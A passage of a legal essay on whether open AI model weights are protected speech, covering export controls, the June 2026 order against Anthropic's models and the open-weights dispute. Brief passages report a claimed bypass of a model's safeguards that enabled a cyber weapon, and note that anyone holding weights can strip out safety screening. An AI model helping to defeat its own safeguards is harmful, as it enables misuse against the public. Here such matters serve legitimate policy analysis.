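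This is a reasonable answer, but it makes his argument depend more on use than on legibility. If nobody can read a file, that is good evidence that people don't share it to be read, but they may still learn from it in other ways. For example, a biologist can study a DNA sequence with software, and a synthesis machine can use the same sequence to build the molecule.

Paradis would reply that the instructions are in the inference code and the weights are only data. Computer scientists do draw that distinction, but it helps his argument less than it seems to, because two language models can run on almost identical inference code. Nearly all the differences in what they can do then come from the weights. A judge worried about function would look at the weights, even if engineers classify them as data.

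Interpretability research, which tries to understand what happens inside a model, complicates the claim that weights are unreadable. Rozenshtein himself makes an exception for "sophisticated computational analysis". Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote that leading experts had needed months to begin to understand one medium-sized model. They were describing the tools of 2024, and a constitutional rule based on those tools' limits would weaken as the tools improved.

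Better tools would still not settle the question in the advocates' favour. A researcher who takes a model apart learns mostly about that model, so Kerr's padlock objection still applies. The advocates would have a stronger argument if they showed that people publish weights so that colleagues can examine and criticise them, as cryptographers did with source code.

### An illustration: two numbers and 70 billion

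Suppose a researcher collects heating bills from several hundred homes and fits a straight line to them. The line puts a home's yearly bill at $200 plus $9 for each square metre of floor, so a 100-square-metre home should cost about $1,100 a year to heat. The numbers 200 and 9 are weights in the same sense as a language model's. A procedure set them to fit the data, and the formula uses them to make predictions. Nobody wrote the 9 in the sense Salib and his co-authors have in mind, but a reader takes it as a finding that each extra square metre goes with about $9 more a year.

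Suppose a company posts a language model with 70 billion weights. Someone reading one number per second would need more than 2,200 years to finish and would still not know what the model could do.

The two coefficients pass the *Junger* test easily, because the researcher uses them to tell other people about heating costs. A utility could also load them into its billing software, but Martin would consider that use when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction.

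A language model's weights are a harder case, because nobody reads them the way programmers read source code. But Krause thinks *Junger* rested only on the possibility of expressive use. If she is right, the First Amendment might cover weights because researchers exchange models to study them. The government would then have to justify its restriction.

Under the Third Circuit's test, even the heating coefficients could count as speech in one setting but not another. A researcher who publishes them in a journal article is informing readers and can say exactly what the coefficients convey. When a thermostat uses them to predict costs, nobody learns anything from the coefficients themselves, so a ban on selling the thermostat would probably not raise a free-speech question.

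Most of Krause's factors weigh against treating a language model's weights as speech. The weights file resembles object code, its usual recipient is a machine, and most people who download it want to run it. If a company alleged only that its weights had scientific value, its claim would probably be dismissed early, as Defense Distributed's was.

A research lab could bring a better case. EleutherAI, a non-profit group, released its Pythia models with copies saved throughout training so that others could study how models change as they learn. Sworn statements from researchers who had compared those copies would closely resemble Bernstein's evidence from cryptographers. But they would support coverage only for that use of weights, not for every open-weight release.

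### Claims that do not need weights to be speech

Some supporters of a free-speech defence are also tired of the slogan. In June 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called for moving "beyond 'code is speech' copium" ("copium" is internet slang for false comfort). In the post, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball asked which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and who outside the AI companies could sue. These questions are useful after the Third Circuit's ruling, and one possible answer is to rely on the rights of a model's users.

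The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. The decision rested on the recipients' rights, so it didn't matter whether the foreign authors had any. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls this the strongest ground for protecting AI outputs, since it doesn't require a human speaker.

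Mark and Scher partly agree, but warn that having a listener is not enough to make something speech, since people can also hear a tree fall. They think courts will protect AI text mainly as the speech of the person using the tool.

Courts have not yet settled the question, as Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) stress in *Intentionally Unintentional*. In a May 2025 order quoted in *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*, a federal judge in Florida wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output was speech. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* argues that many chatbot outputs easily meet the existing tests.

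A restriction on weights can also burden people who want to use a model to write or make pictures. EFF argues that freedom of expression requires access to such tools. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this argument. He writes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game even if the game's object code is not itself speech, and that a limit on weights might likewise violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. Post's film projector example rests on the same idea.

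This route avoids the problem of legibility, but it may lead courts to apply a less demanding test. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein say that tools for expression get weaker protection than speech, and they expect intermediate scrutiny at most. They compare a safety rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which would be lawful even though it would temporarily prevent protesters from burning effigies.

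### Is access through the cloud enough?

Rozenshtein answers the argument about users by pointing out that most of them don't need the weights, since they use closed models or access models through the cloud. This shows only that a restriction may burden most users lightly. Courts consider the size of the burden when they decide whether a restriction is justified, and people who do need the weights would still have a claim.

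Cloud access is also a poor substitute for having the weights for some purposes. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open-weight models help give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. A researcher studying a model's internals usually needs the weights, and so does a writer who wants to keep drafts off a company's servers. Businesses told CDT that hosted models and their terms changed so often that they struggled to keep a product stable.

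Hosted access can also disappear quickly. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was disabling two of its advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government ordered it to suspend access for everyone except US nationals, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Commerce Department later eased the block, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Nobody could have remotely disabled a copy on a user's own computer. Rozenshtein wrote two years before the order, when relying on the cloud looked safer.

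His reply is stronger if the rule is narrow. If the government restricted the weights of only a few very dangerous models and left others available to download, most writers and researchers could carry on much as before. The reply is weakest if the government controls both the weights and the hosted service.

### Developers' choices and *Moody v. NetChoice*

Developers can claim rights of their own without arguing that weights are speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. It returned both cases to the lower courts, but the majority said that compiling and curating other people's speech can be expressive, even when algorithms do the sorting. TechFreedom argues that the same reasoning protects a developer's choices about training data, alignment and guardrails.

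Paradis uses *Moody* to defend the model itself as a curated collection of text. The comparison is imperfect because a social media feed shows users posts the company selected, whereas a language model doesn't normally display its training documents. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool decides what counts.

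*Moody* is most useful against laws that dictate what a model may say. Even Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. *Moody* is less useful against a rule that restricts a model's weights because the model can help someone build a weapon, since such a rule need not concern the developer's opinions.

A developer might also object to being made to build a model. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Özden (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that complying would have meant creating new models. He relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. If his argument is right, it protects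 companies equally whether or not they publish their weights.

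## Government controls on AI models and the open-weights dispute, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first American export control on model weights. The rule capped exports of AI chips country by country and put some model weights on the Commerce Department's control list. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and exempted weights that the developer had published. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would take about four months to reach that threshold.

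Oddly, the exemption meant that a developer might need a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad, but not to publish them. The essay also describes First Amendment protection for code as a "genuine" barrier to controlling published weights, which goes further than any court has gone.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security). A year later, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) still described the rule as one the administration had chosen not to enforce. The government used a different tool the next time it wanted to control a model.

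### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an order from the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR. The order, sent by letter, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

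BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement without public comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule about exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter went well beyond that rule, since it covered foreign nationals of every country and didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

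The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

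On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos again. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending controls that had lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the withdrawal letter.

### Hosted access and published weights

When someone uses a hosted model, they send a prompt and get an answer back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. As Tech Policy Press put it, "What crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology." By contrast, someone who downloads an open-weight model has the working model itself.

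This difference made the June order legally doubtful even apart from the First Amendment. The EAR treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

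One possible answer for the government is that access can leak some of what the weights contain through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. *Harvard Law Review* counters with an analogy from the EAR, which do not count showing object code to a foreign national in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The analogy is good but not conclusive, because distillation happens on an industrial scale and reconstructing source code is slow. Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat particular dangerous outputs as controlled technology. The June letter did not do this, because it named the models and not any outputs.

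The important provision for open weights is section 734.7 of the EAR, which excludes published software and technology from the regulations. *Harvard Law Review* suggests Anthropic might have relied on it too, because the section covers widely disseminated software. That seems a stretch, since Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people without giving any of them a copy.

A developer who posts weights for anyone to download fits the exemption much better, and does not need to argue that weights are speech while the exemption applies. But the exemption is only a regulation, and the Commerce Department could amend it to exclude weights, as it excluded encryption software in the 1990s. A publisher would then have to rely on the Constitution.

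### EFF returns to its 1990s argument

On 18 June EFF published a post on the June order with a section headed "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech." EFF recalled its challenge to the encryption controls and argued that restricting access to AI models raises "the same constitutional and speech concerns." It objected most strongly to controls that officials impose on their own, without clear and fair standards, but acknowledged that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might justify limited regulation.

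The June letter resembles the encryption rules more in its procedure than in what it controlled. Both gave officials wide discretion. But Bernstein wanted to publish his program so that other people could read it, whereas Anthropic kept its weights secret and sold the use of them. The reasoning in *Bernstein* and *Junger* concerns programmers who exchange ideas in code, so it hardly applies to a service whose code the customers never see. EFF's argument about users' access to tools for expression is stronger.

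EFF also saw the order as part of a campaign to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Such a retaliation claim concerns what the company said, so a company in any industry could make it equally well. Courts have reached different results on the Pentagon's earlier labeling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, and in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel one under a different law, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

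### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, challenged the June order directly on 23 June by suing in federal court in Washington. The company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential."

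Legion claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The APA claim faced an obstacle because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the APA's judicial review provisions.

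The argument closest to free speech was statutory. IEEPA, which presidents use for economic sanctions, bars them from restricting "informational materials," and Legion argued that this limit protected the models. *Harvard Law Review* considers it arguable that models fit that description. But the Commerce Department had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such limit.

Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. As a result, no court ruled on any of these claims. Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

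Informal control continued after the June order ended. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, the White House had issued an executive order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, calls the result "essentially a licensing regime" whose rules officials seemed to be making up as they went. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for these reviews but did not publish it, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only." Informal pressure is harder to challenge in court than a written rule because when a company agrees to delay a release, there is no order for a judge to review.

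### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones. Reports soon followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were already warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights, and noted that companies with closed models stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones.

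Nvidia organised the industry's reply, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. An early version had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. The count later reached 77, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. OpenAI and Google had joined by 27 July, so within a week OpenAI had both warned Washington about open weights and signed a letter defending them. These positions are compatible, since a company can worry about a technology and still oppose restricting it, but they could confuse policymakers.

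The letter argues that open weights let a business adapt a model without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. It also argues that they improve security by giving defenders models as capable as the ones attackers use and by letting outside researchers look for weaknesses. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

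Their letter never mentions free speech or the First Amendment, and the omission did little harm to their case. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the voluntary federal review apparently leaves out open-weight models, and attributes this partly to the campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. Companies that can persuade officials on economic grounds have little reason to risk a test case on whether weights are speech.

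Speech arguments came mostly from outside the industry. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

### Anthropic's position and the security case

Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. In a post on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the people most likely to misuse a model.

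The post instead supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) argues in its full headline that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good."

These measures raise different constitutional questions. A limit on selling chips to China restricts hardware, and nobody seriously argues that a chip is speech. Mandatory testing before release, however, could restrict publication. Amodei had written earlier in the summer that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found too dangerous. A government test that developers must pass before they may publish is in effect a licence. If courts decide that weights are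 speech, that requirement would be a prior restraint, however reasonable the test.

The security case for some limit on open weights is that users can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. A company that hosts a model can screen prompts, watch for abuse and cut off a user, but someone who downloads the weights can strip out the screening. Kahn adds that, according to researchers, an attacker with the weights can always find a way past the safeguards trained into a model.

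Whether defenders gain as much as attackers probably depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, the letter's argument is plausible, because a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that defenders need the better model first, since attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. The argument is even weaker for biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic-level virus, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. A court asked to uphold a limit on weights would find evidence of biological risk more persuasive than a general warning about open models.

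Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that miss their aims and rely more on the companies that provide access to models, because these companies can often detect abuse. This approach works when an open model runs on a commercial cloud service, but much less well when an attacker runs it on their own machines.

### Does a foreign publisher change the analysis?

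Moonshot itself would have a weak claim because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Americans who want to download the model do have First Amendment rights, including the right to receive information, which the Court recognised in *Lamont*. Barthold, in the TechFreedom paper on AI outputs, describes this right as covering ideas "regardless of source." An American website that hosts the files could also sue. Any of these plaintiffs would still have to show that the First Amendment covers the weights or the plaintiff's use of them.

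The obvious precedent for the government is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and relied on the government's fear that China could collect data on some 170 million American users. Techdirt compares the arguments for restricting Chinese models with those made against TikTok.

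One weakness of the TikTok comparison is that TikTok sent data to its owner's systems, whereas a company can run a downloaded model on its own servers and send nothing to China. The government would therefore need another justification, such as hidden flaws in the weights or dangerous capabilities. Dangerous capabilities would not easily justify singling out Chinese models if American open models had them too.

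A ban would also need a legal basis other than the export rules, which cover what leaves the country. The government could try the emergency powers in IEEPA, but that law's limit on restricting informational materials would apply directly. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied partly on that limit to block an order against TikTok. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new statute, as it eventually did for TikTok.

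By the autumn the discussion had turned to what a lawful and workable restriction would look like. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. In November Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, was still asking whether anyone could implement a ban.

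### A release licence with First Amendment safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any regime that licenses them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. This is sensible advice for a government that wants its rules to last. Without those safeguards, a court that found weights to be speech could strike down the whole scheme at once, as Judge Patel did with the encryption rules. If courts instead hold that weights are not speech, the safeguards will have added some time and paperwork.

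Suppose Congress required a licence to publish the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The statute lets the agency object on one ground only, that tests show the model would give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A developer applies on 1 March. The three safeguards from *Freedman* would then work roughly like this:

1. The agency has until 31 March to decide. If it misses the deadline, the developer may publish.
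2. If the agency objects, a court must rule quickly, say by 30 April.
3. The agency has to bring that case itself and prove the danger. The developer doesn't have to prove that the model is safe.

The June order had none of this. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) what criteria the department would use to grant a licence or lift the requirement, how long a decision would take and who would make it. A company should be able to find those answers in the rule before applying for a licence.

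Thirty days is short for a pre-release review, but not unreasonable. EFF says the voluntary federal system encourages companies to submit models 30 days before release, and Anthropic says that it, two governments' testers and outside groups spent thousands of hours probing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The burden of proof is a harder problem. Mark and Scher suggest aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear safety rules as models for AI licensing. In those systems, the product generally waits until the applicant has shown that it is safe enough, which is the opposite of *Freedman*'s default. Whether every licensing scheme needs *Freedman*'s default is unsettled, so courts might uphold a law that puts the burden on the applicant, but Congress would risk having it struck down.

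The main objection to such a licence is that a mistake in the developer's favour is permanent. If the agency misses its deadline because a test ran late, the developer can release the weights, and no later ruling can bring them back. The Fifth Circuit gave the same reason for keeping Defense Distributed's gun files offline while that case continued. Developers can withdraw hosted models, however. Anthropic withdrew two within hours of the June order, and the government later allowed them back. So the case for approval before release is stronger for open weights than for the hosted models that the government restricted.

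Still, the fact that a release can't be undone doesn't justify an open-ended delay. A newspaper can't recall a printed secret either, yet courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. If officials could delay every irreversible publication until they felt sure, the deadline would mean nothing. It would be better to let a judge extend the deadline for a short, fixed time when the agency has specific evidence of grave harm and needs to finish a test. In the meantime, the developer could offer hosted access, which would give users some of the model's value but wouldn't help researchers who need the weights.

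The agency would also have to show that stopping this release would make a difference. If a foreign developer has already published a model that gives the same help with a biological weapon, holding back an American one protects very few people. After Kimi K3, a court would probably ask early in the case whether such a foreign model exists.
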